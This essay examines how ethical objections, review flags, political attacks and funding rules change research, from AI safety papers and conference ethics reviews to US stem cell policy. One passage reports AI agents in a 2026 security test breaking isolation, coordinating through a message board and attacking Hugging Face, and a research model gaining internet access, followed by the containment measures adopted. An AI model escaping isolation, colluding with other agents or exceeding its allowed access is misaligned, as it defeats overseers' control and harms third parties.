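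Ethics papers are a rough comparison group. Their share stayed flat, even though ethics campaigners were at least as active as safety campaigners and the field had its own conferences, NSF money and mathematical definitions of fairness. The new models made safety questions answerable. They gave ethics researchers new material too, but most ethics problems did not depend on them. Allocating loans or bail fairly, for example, was as easy to study in 2020 as in 2025.

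Few of the newcomers to safety seem to have come from ethics. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either ethics or safety, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. Their data cover co-authorship, not researchers' previous work, but a large migration from ethics to safety should have left more links. The newcomers are more likely to be students and people from other parts of machine learning.

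Ethical arguments still had an effect, but earlier and on fewer people. Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these philosophers' worries into five technical problems. A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them motivated by the same worries, showed that they could train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. That method became the basis of alignment training and helped make ChatGPT possible. As with Dwork and privacy, a debate persuaded a few able people to define a problem, and the rest of the field took it up years later, once it was tractable and useful to companies. The 2023 campaigns came after this groundwork and probably brought in some students, but those students would have had little to work on without the models.

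The influence did not extend to the concerns of the older ethics campaigns. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Silva considers this a moral failure of the field, but concedes that the definitions are designed to class most work on racial bias as ethics. However, Silva also checked the wording of papers in every class, and found that only three of 254 papers on race described racial harm as a safety problem.

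### The campaign to pace AI in 2026

The current campaign seeks a slower pace of AI development, which neither funders nor publishers can supply. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. As with the 1974 recombinant DNA letter, the people doing the research raised the alarm. But Berg's group asked colleagues to stop two types of experiment immediately, while the 2026 signatories asked a government to prepare the means of slowing down later.

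The letter appeared in July, the same month as a serious accident. During a security test, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluation group METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact through a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported that month. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

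*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company has changed its practices and now runs frontier training without a live internet connection. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

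These changes are procedural and closely resemble the containment rules of 1976. Testing the barriers is a new research task, as breeding weakened bacteria was for Curtiss. OpenAI has resumed the training it interrupted, so its main research problems appear to be the same. One of its pauses lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, compared with seven months for the recombinant DNA moratorium.

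The letter's effects are harder to find. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In November Amodei proposed a law that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Reuters reported in December that six companies had promised the White House that they would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. On the scale of change, most of this is still wording, and the promised audits would be procedure. Either the employees' letter or the break-in may have encouraged all of it.

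The letter and the accidents came so close together that dates alone can't separate their effects on OpenAI, but the changes OpenAI made are better evidence. A company responding to the letter would have worked on ways to measure and limit how fast AI improves. OpenAI cut the internet connection and built a faster off switch, which addressed faults the accidents had exposed. Network engineers also responded to exposed faults after Snowden, as did the Census Bureau after its own experiment.

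AI progress has not visibly slowed. METR (November 2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's figures that the ability of the company's base models to predict text had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the three years before. Much of that period came before the letter, so the figure is better evidence of the pace the campaign wants to slow than of whether it has failed. The tools the signatories want would require research, for instance on how one country could verify that another's laboratories had slowed down. If governments or companies pay for that work and researchers leave other projects to do it, the letter will have changed what they study, even if nobody uses the tools.

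## Do researchers change their work or only its description?

Counts of published papers can show that a field has moved towards a topic, but not how a particular research team responded to an objection. Conference ethics reviews are better evidence for that. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and a few conferences make public both the objection and the paper it concerned, so anyone can check what the team did next.

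### What the conferences ask of authors

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a section on the work's broader impact, covering harms as well as benefits. They also let technical reviewers flag a paper for a second review by ethics experts. According to the organisers' report on the first year, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), thirteen papers received an ethics review. The organisers rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions. Some authors had to rewrite the impact section, while others had to change the research itself, for example by removing a problematic dataset.

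In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, because authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed these questions. The checklist covers reproducibility and good research practice, and includes a question about whether the authors discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors could omit that discussion without risking rejection for it. NeurIPS (2021) also issued guidelines with questions such as whether a dataset identifies people or contains bias against protected groups.

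Ethics flags have lasted longer than the compulsory statements. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reproduces the form that reviewers used in 2026 at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. It has an optional box for flagging a paper, a list of concerns such as discrimination, privacy and legal compliance, and a space to explain the problem. NeurIPS (2026) was still recruiting volunteer ethics reviewers in May, asking each to read up to five papers.

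The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 meant its ethics reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive", according to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions. The organisers accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, which all eight met, and rejected one because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. NAACL, a conference on language software, conditionally accepted seven papers the same year. According to its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, most of their authors had to clarify how they had handled research on people.

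Flags are also an unreliable guide to which papers have a problem. In 2022, 115 of the 419 flagged papers in the main part of NeurIPS had no stated concern. The organisers read those 115 and found no apparent ethical issue in 103 (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*). The share of submissions with a flag fell from 4.4% in 2022 to 3.8% in 2023, which NeurIPS (2023) took as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But in 2023 the organisers also began to require reviewers in the main part to name a specific concern, so the fall may only reflect fewer careless flags.

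### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. Half were shorter than about 138 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", while the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. About 10% of papers effectively declined to discuss their impact. The share was 25% among theory papers, where the organisers had told authors they could decline, and 1% among papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

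Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative", though Ashurst and colleagues call their measure crude. They also cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors reported spending less than two hours on the statement. Two hours at the end of a project can hardly have changed the research. But 16% of respondents had asked someone outside their team for help, and some who supported the requirement said its most valuable part was thinking about the question.

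When the statement became optional, most authors stopped writing one. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found a discussion of effects on society in 768 papers from 2021, about a third of that year's total. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of these discussions. In 26 the authors proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five they had carried one out. One of the five teams worried about the energy needed to train large models and devised a more efficient algorithm. Machine-learning researchers want efficient algorithms anyway, so even this example may not be a response to an ethical concern. Other authors blamed possible harms on malicious users, or argued that their whole subfield had the same problem.

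Liu and colleagues also read the 96 public ethics reviews of 50 papers from that year. The reviewers recommended adding material in 64 reviews and removing something in only six. Authors who replied always accepted at least some of the advice. One team had used the dataset 80 Million Tiny Images because an earlier conference paper had used it, although its creators had withdrawn it on ethical grounds. The team agreed to switch to another dataset, an easy change of method.

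Ethics reviewers therefore mostly asked authors to change the text of their papers. An author who added a paragraph on misuse may have done everything the reviewer wanted, so changing only the wording does not always mean the author evaded the criticism.

### What happened to 446 flagged papers

These studies end when the conference accepts or rejects a paper. In September 2026 Nishi and colleagues published the first results on what authors did afterwards, when the reviewers who had objected could no longer influence them. They studied ICLR because it publishes every submission, even rejected ones, along with the reviews.

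The team collected 47,893 ICLR submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag. The yearly number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of all the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team then looked for later versions of these papers in OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research publications. Authors often change a paper's title, summary or list of co-authors before submitting it elsewhere, so the search combined several of these details. It produced 601 likely matches, and the team read each pair of papers and kept 446.

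For each pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the parts of the two versions that it concerned.

| What authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 370 papers (83%), the authors left the criticised work as it was. In the other 76 (17%), they made changes such as adding safety tests, obtaining consent, removing details that identified people, or restricting access to the data. They changed the method in 62 papers, about one in seven of all the papers, whether or not they also changed the procedure.

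The 17% may be too high as a measure of the flags' effect. The study has no comparison group of papers without flags, and authors revise most rejected papers before resubmitting them. Safety tests also became more common in these years for other reasons, so some of the 76 teams might have added them anyway.

It may also be too low, because some flags were mistaken. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35% of the papers that received two ethics reviews. If ICLR's flags were wrong as often, only about 290 of the 446 papers had a real problem, and the 76 that changed would be about a quarter of them.

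The larger uncertainty concerns the projects that disappeared. Nishi and colleagues traced only 24% of the flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or that authors had withdrawn. Some of the other 1,411 are probably still under review or have changed too much to recognise, and some teams gave up. If flags had led teams to abandon one in ten of these, they would have ended 141 projects, almost twice as many as the 76 that changed. Flags seem unlikely to have ended many projects, because the reviewers' other complaints were usually technical, but Nishi and colleagues cannot rule it out.

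### Why concessions vanish after rejection

In the 25 review histories that the team read in full, authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but the concessions did not appear in the next version. In six cases, the authors were already following the practice in question before the flag.

The timing of conference review helps explain the lost concessions. Authors answer their reviewers while the reviewers can still change their scores, so a promise may help get the paper accepted. If the conference rejects it, those reviewers have no further say, and the next conference's reviewers normally do not know about the flag.

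Suppose a team has trained a program on photographs of people who never consented, and a reviewer objects. The team promises to use other photographs, but the conference rejects the paper because its results are weak. Replacing the photographs and improving the results would each take two months. The team knows that the weak results will probably trouble the next reviewers too.

A second panel is unlikely to raise the same ethical concern as the first. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. On those figures, a paper flagged by one committee has about a one in eight chance of being flagged by another. Reviewers within a panel seldom agree either. Bengio and colleagues report that 97% of the flagged papers were flagged by only one reviewer, and Nishi's team found that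 in most cases only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern. In at least one case, that reviewer scored the paper higher than the reviewers who had not flagged it, so fixing the ethical problem would have done little to get it accepted.

A new panel can also check only what the authors have written. One reviewer interviewed for *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) doubted that anyone could tell from a paper whether the work had been ethical: "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up."

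Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to an interview, and three accepted. One said that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers". Another compared review to a "coin flip" and had rewritten the introduction and summary but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. The third considered several criticisms fair. That team cut the disputed part, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling, but the author still called the process "editorial". Three volunteers cannot represent a field, and authors who had changed a project because of a flag may have been more or less willing to talk about it, but these accounts fit the review histories.

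The conditional acceptances at NeurIPS in 2021 support the same conclusion. All eight teams met their conditions while the organisers could still withhold publication. Nishi's team proposes extending that pressure by requiring authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags and how they responded. An independent ethics reviewer would then check the concern. The team also recommends a review before the experiments start, when authors can still change them easily.

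Luccioni and colleagues write that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford have set up internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. Luccioni's group ran that process, so it had an interest in showing that the process was influential. Stanford releases certain grants only after a panel has discussed the project's risks with the researchers. In a survey and interviews that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2021, 58% of participating researchers said the panel had influenced the design of their project. These are self-reports from a small group, but they suggest that conferences may have influenced some research by giving other institutions the idea of ethics review. None of the conference studies followed authors to their next project, where a flag might have had more effect than on a finished paper.

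### Grants under attack in Congress

Politicians can threaten the funding for a scientist's whole career. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. He called the studies "much less worthy of taxpayer funding" than work on devastating diseases. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes.

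That October, members of Congress questioned the NIH director about ten grants. A committee employee then mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had compiled the list. Most of the grants concerned sexual behaviour, drug use or other subjects related to HIV. The NIH reviewed all the grants, judged them scientifically sound and cancelled none.

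In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) studied how researchers responded after their grants came under attack. She interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006, then sent a survey to all 162, of whom 82 replied. About half of the respondents (51%) said they now removed sensitive words from their grant applications, including "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange". One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'."

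In about 24% of the answers, people described changing more than their wording, though many had changed that too. Seven percent of respondents had reframed a study to make it less politically sensitive. One gave up research on single people with minority sexual preferences and studied sexual health in married heterosexual couples instead. Seventeen percent had dropped a study or chosen not to renew it. One team had already received reviewers' comments on a proposal about men who have sex with men, but put it aside because of the political climate. Four people changed jobs, including one who left the country and one who left academic research.

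About 10% said the attack had made them more determined to finish their work and publicise it. Some were proud to be on the list. Yet even these researchers censored themselves in some ways.

The threat worked even though nobody lost a grant. Over half of respondents thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only a third thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner attributes this apparent contradiction to self-censorship, because respondents expected to keep getting funded if they described their work carefully. NIH staff often recommended the wording changes. A few researchers said the advice sometimes went further, and one said it amounted to "doing a different project".

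Kempner warns that the survey cannot prove that the controversy caused these changes. Respondents were recalling events from two or three years earlier, and their careers had changed since then. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, while three people declined because they feared a subpoena. But even if none of the 80 people who did not reply had changed anything, about 12% of everyone on the lists would have reframed or dropped a study.

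### Avoiding topics in 2025

By late 2025, 21 American states had passed laws limiting what universities may teach about subjects such as race and gender. Between September and November that year, the research organisation Ithaka S+R surveyed academics in all fields for *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026). Of the 4,003 whose answers it analysed, 20% said they had avoided certain research topics because of state laws or policies. In states that limit teaching in this way, the figure was 29%.

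Researchers in education and nursing were more likely than social scientists to have avoided a topic, and mathematicians were less likely. This pattern would be expected if the laws caused the avoidance, because mathematicians rarely study anything the laws concern. But Ithaka S+R emailed more than 225,000 people and received replies from only about 3%. Academics who were angry about the laws probably replied more often than those who had hardly noticed them, so 20% may be well above the true figure. The survey also did not measure what researchers studied instead.

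### What the three studies can show together

| Study | Who or what it covers | Source of pressure | Evidence | Change beyond wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishi and colleagues | 446 rejected or withdrawn AI papers | A reviewer's ethics flag | Two versions of each paper | 17% changed methods or procedures |
| Kempner | 82 scientists with NIH grants | Attacks by politicians and a lobbying group | Scientists' own reports | 24% reframed or dropped studies |
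| Ithaka S+R | 4,003 US academics | State laws and policies | Academics' own reports | 20% avoided topics |

The percentage for the attack in Congress is about one and a half times the percentage for ethics flags, but this ratio doesn't measure their relative effectiveness. A paper is one finished project, while a scientist has several projects and plans, and so more chances to report a change. Nishi's team looked for changes that the authors might not have mentioned, while the surveys relied on what people remembered and were willing to say. The aims also differed, since a flag is usually a request to do the same project more carefully, while Toomey wanted the NIH to stop paying for the projects.

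A comparison of two versions also leaves out abandoned projects, which Kempner's respondents described. Her survey cannot show whether a study that a respondent described as reframed had really changed.

The comparison does suggest that researchers consider future work easier to change than finished work. Kempner's scientists were deciding what to propose next, and some of them changed the problem itself. The ICLR authors had already done their research and would have had to discard it to change the problem. The 2003 case also shows that redirecting research does not always improve it. Scientists avoided topics including condom use and childhood sexual abuse, and the people whom the research might have helped had no say in the decision.

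### Why counting words can mislead

Relabelling makes a favoured topic seem to grow, and it can also exaggerate a topic's decline. When politicians attack a topic, researchers remove its vocabulary, so keyword searches overstate how fast it is shrinking.

Suppose 100 grants mention sex workers before an attack. Afterwards, 24 of the researchers drop or change their studies. The other 76 continue, but half of them replace the phrase with something vaguer. A keyword search now finds 38 grants, an apparent fall of 62%, when the true fall is 24%. If some researchers had avoided the phrase from the beginning, the search would have missed their work both before and after the attack.

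Most of the scientists on the 2003 list assumed that the Traditional Values Coalition had found them with a keyword search of the NIH's public grants database. They changed their wording to avoid the next search, which also hid their work from scholars using the same database. As Kempner points out, this makes it hard to check whether funding for research on sexuality fell. Counts of AI papers on fairness could mislead in the same way after the federal cancellations of 2025, even if a language model classifies the papers, because it would still rely on their wording.

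Conference organisers have a similar problem. In 2021 and 2022 the NeurIPS organisers searched for topics such as surveillance and face generation to find papers that reviewers should have flagged. The search might have missed a paper that described such a system in more neutral terms.

### What changed inside companies

Papers are only part of AI research, and companies decide what most people eventually use. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI in companies. "Responsible AI" here covers work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns.

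The review describes considerable changes in procedure. In the earlier studies, developers who worried about bias usually tested for it without a set process, often after a public scandal. Since 2023, researchers have found companies with specialist posts, internal rules and regular fairness tests. Some employees' performance targets now include documenting how well a model works. A few studies from 2024 and 2025 describe teams that look for bias in the training data while they are still defining the problem, early enough to change the method.

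But more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies gave this work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Teams lacked time and staff, and managers often resisted checks that would delay a launch. Companies usually involved users only after finishing a product's main features, so users could point out faults but had little influence on the basic design. Many employees also lacked training. In one study, developers tried to make a model fair by deleting data on people's sex, which a model can often infer from other data. In another, developers ran every fairness measure in a software package and then chose which results to use to argue that the model was fair.

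Deng and colleagues warn that the new committees and reviews could become symbolic compliance of the kind Edelman found among American employers, and think this may already be happening in AI. The developers who described rewriting privacy policies to match their software gave a small example of this.

There is little evidence about the products themselves. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two included controlled experiments. Most of the research concerns older predictive systems, such as credit scoring, and Deng's group calls for studies inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI products. That might have inclined them to emphasise progress, so their emphasis on its limits is more convincing.

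Regulation was one of the best arguments employees had for getting more staff and money. Before a law took effect, companies often wrote policies, created posts and set up reviews because they expected inspectors to ask for them. Hardly any of the studies compared a product before and after such a review, so they cannot show how often the new staff changed what the company sold.

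## When ethical objections limit funding, does research stop or move?

Some of the scientists Kempner surveyed had dropped studies, but nobody could tell whether others took them up. Research on human embryonic stem cells shows more clearly what happens next, because in the United States a moral objection became a funding rule at a known time, 9 p.m. on 9 August 2001.

Embryonic stem cells come from an embryo about a week old. They can divide indefinitely in a dish and develop into any tissue in the body, so researchers hope to use them to replace cells lost to diabetes or Parkinson's disease. Removing the stem cells destroys the embryo, which many opponents regard as ending a human life. Scientists call the cells descended from one embryo a line. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin made the first human lines in 1998.

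### The rule of August 2001

Since 1995 Congress had forbidden federal spending on research that created or destroyed human embryos, so Thomson used money from a company, Geron. In 1999 the health department's chief lawyer concluded that the ban did not cover work on the stem cells themselves, because they are not embryos. The NIH invited applications in August 2000 and planned to review them the following March. After George W. Bush took office in January, his administration put the applications on hold.

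Bush then chose a compromise. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), federal money could pay for research on existing lines, "where the life and death decision has already been made", but not on lines from embryos destroyed later. NIH criteria required that scientists had begun to extract the cells before the announcement, that the embryo was left over from fertility treatment, and that the donors had consented without financial inducement. The rule covered only federal money, so states, companies and charities could still pay for new lines.

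Whether Bush's policy was a restriction depends on what it is compared with. The NIH had never made a grant for human embryonic stem cell research before the policy, and by 2005 the federal government was spending about $24 million a year on it. But scientists had expected wider support under the plans of 2000, and they had fewer cell lines to work with than the more than 60 Bush spoke of. The NIH's register eventually listed 78 attempts to make a line, but laboratories could order only 21 lines. Most of the eligible lines had also been in contact with mouse cells, which made them poor candidates for treating patients. A laboratory that used private money for newer lines had to keep that work physically separate from anything a federal grant paid for.

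*Executive Order 13505* (Obama, 2009) revoked the rule on 9 March 2009. Congress's older ban remained, so federal money still could not pay anyone to destroy an embryo. The NIH approved the first new stem cell lines that December.

### Comparing fields and countries

Furman and colleagues estimated the rule's effect using difference in differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar, unaffected group. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. The invented figures below show how it works when both fields and countries differ.

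| Papers per year (invented) | Before the rule | After the rule | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells, US | 50 | 90 | 1.8 times |
| Embryonic stem cells, other countries | 50 | 150 | 3 times |
| Comparison field, US | 100 | 200 | 2 times |
| Comparison field, other countries | 100 | 250 | 2.5 times |

The rule is estimated to have reduced the number of US papers on embryonic research by 25%. A before-and-after comparison would miss this effect, because the US count rose from 50 to 90. Output elsewhere tripled over the same period, but other countries were catching up with the US in many sciences, so the US would not have been expected to triple its own output to 150 even without the rule. In the comparison field, which had no rule, the growth factor for US output was 0.8 times the factor elsewhere. If embryonic research had followed the same pattern, the US would have published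 50 × 3 × 0.8 = 120 papers, compared with the actual 90.

Furman and colleagues applied this reasoning to citations, which trace follow-on research because anyone who builds on Thomson's cells will normally cite Thomson. They took 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells from an NIH report of June 2001 and counted how often researchers in the US and elsewhere cited them each year from 1996 to 2007. For comparison they used 51 leading papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing chosen genes. American researchers had also pioneered that field in 1998, but it had no special funding rule. Its techniques differed enough that laboratories could not easily switch between the two fields.

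US follow-on research fell 35 to 40% below the expected level. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was 21%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Part of the drop came too early for the August 2001 rule to explain. US output was already 51% below expectation in 2001, though scientists must have done most of the research published that year before August. Furman and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about the NIH's plans after the 2000 election. But output was also an estimated 36% below expectation in 1999, when there was no new policy to react to. The early numbers are small, so a single year's estimate can mislead.

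Furman's group also tried two other comparisons, which give some idea of how firm the result is.

| Comparison group | US shortfall, 2002–2003 | US shortfall, 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | 59% | 29% |
| Neighbouring papers in the same journals | 46% | 22% |
| Other stem cell research | 36% | None |

All three comparisons show a large drop in 2002 and 2003, but the comparison with other stem cell research shows no lasting shortfall. Furman and colleagues distrust that comparison because laboratories that could not use new embryonic lines might have switched to adult or animal cells. However, such switching would have raised US output in the comparison field and made the shortfall look larger. Either embryonic research recovered more fully than the RNA interference comparison suggests, or the dispute discouraged American stem cell research in general.

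### Why the two main studies disagree

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded instead that the rule had no significant effect on the total amount of American research, apart from a brief lag in the early 2000s. They searched a large database and found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published by 2010. US authors had a 34% share of these papers, the same as their share in RNA interference. Their share in other stem cell research was 31%, or 29% counting from 1999.

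The period covered explains much of the disagreement. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, which include the years when Furman's group found the worst losses. Even if Americans had written none of those 42, their share of the total would have fallen by less than one percentage point. The share for the whole decade therefore mostly reflects its second half, when the two studies' results are much closer.

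The studies also measured different things. A paper can cite Thomson without using embryonic cells. Furman's group counted 442 US papers that cited the core work by the end of 2001, more than ten times the number of embryonic stem cell papers that Vakili's group found worldwide over a longer period. Most of the early citations must therefore have come from neighbouring research, reviews or commentary. A fall in them could mean that fewer Americans were moving towards the field, which Vakili's count of finished embryonic stem cell papers would miss.

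Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012) side with Vakili, reporting in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* that the American contribution stayed high throughout. In earlier work, Löser had explained the dispute the same way, saying that researchers find a decline if they define the field by citations to Thomson but not if they count papers that made or used the cells.

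Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, also counted papers, but split them by period and type of work. Their figures show the American recovery, but also that the evidence about its starting point is weak.

| Period | US share, embryonic stem cells | US share, RNA interference | US share, deriving new lines (US papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | 22% | 47% | 25% (2) |
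| 2002–2005 | 30% | 39% | 14% (5) |
| 2006–2008 | 31% | 34% | 27% (30) |

On these counts, the US gained ground in embryonic research while the rule was in force and lost ground in RNA interference, the opposite of what a damaging rule would produce. But the 22% is based on 14 American papers. The field had barely begun, so there is no reliable baseline from before the rule, and neither this count nor Vakili's can rule out that Americans would have done better without it.

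The rule and the uncertainty around it probably held back American work for two or three years and had a much smaller effect after that. Walters estimated that the recombinant DNA guidelines caused a delay of about the same length.

### New cell lines

The clearest sign of harm is that the American share of papers on deriving new lines fell from 25% to 14% after 2001, before recovering (last column of the table). Moon and Cho consider the fall statistically significant, but it amounts to only about six papers. Americans published five of the 36 derivation papers from 2002 to 2005, and at their usual 30% share they would have published about 11.

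The 2001 policy also discouraged the creation of new lines only indirectly, by restricting what scientists could do with them afterwards. Moon and Cho describe it as forbidding the use of federal money to make new lines, but Congress had forbidden that in 1995, and it remained forbidden after 2009. Under the 2001 policy, a laboratory that made a line with private money could not study it on a federal grant, and neither could most of its colleagues elsewhere, which removed much of the reason to make one.

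Some laboratories created new embryonic stem cell lines despite the limits on federal funding. Rockefeller University's *Rockefeller human embryonic stem cell lines now available through NIH registry* describes two lines that Ali Brivanlou's laboratory derived in 2005 with money from a diabetes charity. They were among the first 13 lines that the NIH approved under the new rules.

Other American researchers worked with foreign colleagues. Of the 37 American papers on deriving embryonic stem cell lines, 26 (70%) had a co-author abroad, usually in a country with looser rules, compared with 37% of papers on turning the cells into particular tissues and 23% of papers on RNA interference. Some laboratories may have used these collaborations to get around the rule. But American researchers could also use connections they already had, since 10 of the 14 American embryonic stem cell papers from before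 2002 had foreign co-authors, and Thomson had collaborated for years with a scientist in Israel.

A rule about materials might also have influenced which cells scientists used. Studies have attributed the field's reliance on a few lines, particularly two of Thomson's, to this rule. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* questions this explanation. One reason to doubt it is that scientists outside the US favoured the same few lines, though the rule did not bind them.

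### Who could move

Whether American scientists could continue as before depended a good deal on their employer. Furman's group found an average shortfall of about 33% at the 25 leading research universities and 46% at other American institutions. The leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but the others had not fully recovered by 2007. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Several of its professors ran a separate laboratory for embryonic work, as the rule required. Scientists at universities without such donors had fewer ways to continue.

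State governments then replaced much of the missing federal money. In 2004 Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research. New Jersey was the first state to pay out grants, in December 2005. In 2007 the states together provided $250 million, nearly three times what the NIH spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2008. Part of the American recovery came before this money arrived, so donors and foreign partners must have started it.

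State funding visibly affected where the research took place. Vakili and colleagues compared states that began paying for it in 2005 or 2006, states that began a year or two later, and states that never did. Paper counts followed similar trends in all three groups until about 2007, then rose steeply in the early states and fell in those that paid nothing. California produced 30% of American papers and Massachusetts 12%. Both states were already strong in biology, which is partly why they voted for the money, so the funding does not explain the whole difference.

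Company research shows a similar dip, but it is doubtful that the funding rule caused it. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, counted new projects to treat patients with living cells. American companies started 26 in 2002 and 10 in 2005, while foreign companies started 5 in 2002 and 24 in 2005. American companies were ahead again by 2006. Huang and Jong attribute the dip to the funding rule, which they think made the whole field look risky. But their count covers every kind of cell therapy, and doctors did not test a treatment made from embryonic stem cells in a patient until 2010, so most of these projects must have used cells that the rule did not restrict.

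Whether moving the research counts as a failure depends on what the objectors wanted. Bush's stated aim was that taxpayers should not encourage the destruction of more embryos, and the rule achieved that, at least for federal taxpayers. It did much less for people who wanted fewer embryos destroyed, because laboratories kept making new stem cell lines with other money, and Californians ended up paying for far more embryonic stem cell research than the NIH did.

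### Countries with stricter rules

Some countries restricted the research itself, whoever paid for it. Germany let scientists work on existing embryonic stem cell lines but prohibited making new ones. Italy and Austria were stricter. Vakili and colleagues classified ten such countries, including France and Japan, as "constrained" and 34 more permissive ones as "flexible."

The constrained countries produced 11% of embryonic stem cell papers, compared with 28% of other stem cell papers over the same years and 25% of papers on RNA interference. Germany's share of embryonic work was half its share of other stem cell work, and Japan's was less than half. The flexible countries produced 54% of the embryonic papers and 43% of the other stem cell papers, and South Korea, Israel and Singapore were especially far above their usual shares. Several people Dominique McMahon interviewed in China, India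 and Brazil said that American reluctance had made the field a good one to enter.

A legal limit on research therefore seems to have had a much larger effect within a country than a limit on one source of money. Scientists in the constrained countries could not get around it by finding a donor. Many probably worked on adult or animal stem cells instead, since those countries kept their usual share of that research. The objection changed these scientists' methods and perhaps the problems they studied. The world lost much less research, because scientists elsewhere took up the work.

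This comparison has two weaknesses. Countries that pass strict laws may also have fewer scientists who want to do the research, so the laws may not explain the whole gap. The classification is also debatable, because Vakili and colleagues count Japan as constrained while Moon and Cho count it as permissive. Without Japan, the constrained countries would have 7% of embryonic papers and 19% of other stem cell papers, so the gap would remain large.

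### Did the objection produce an alternative?

An objection can also lead scientists to look for a way to get the same result without the part people object to. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University turned mouse skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. In November 2007 Yamanaka's group and Thomson's both reported doing this with human cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells are adult cells reprogrammed, without using an embryo, so that they can again become any tissue.

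Moral concern seems to have affected Yamanaka's choice of problem. He told the *New York Times* in 2007 that he had once looked at an embryo through a microscope at a friend's fertility clinic, thought there was little difference between it and his daughters, and decided there had to be another way. Like Dwork's remark about Nissenbaum, this is a scientist's own account of a motive, given after a great success.

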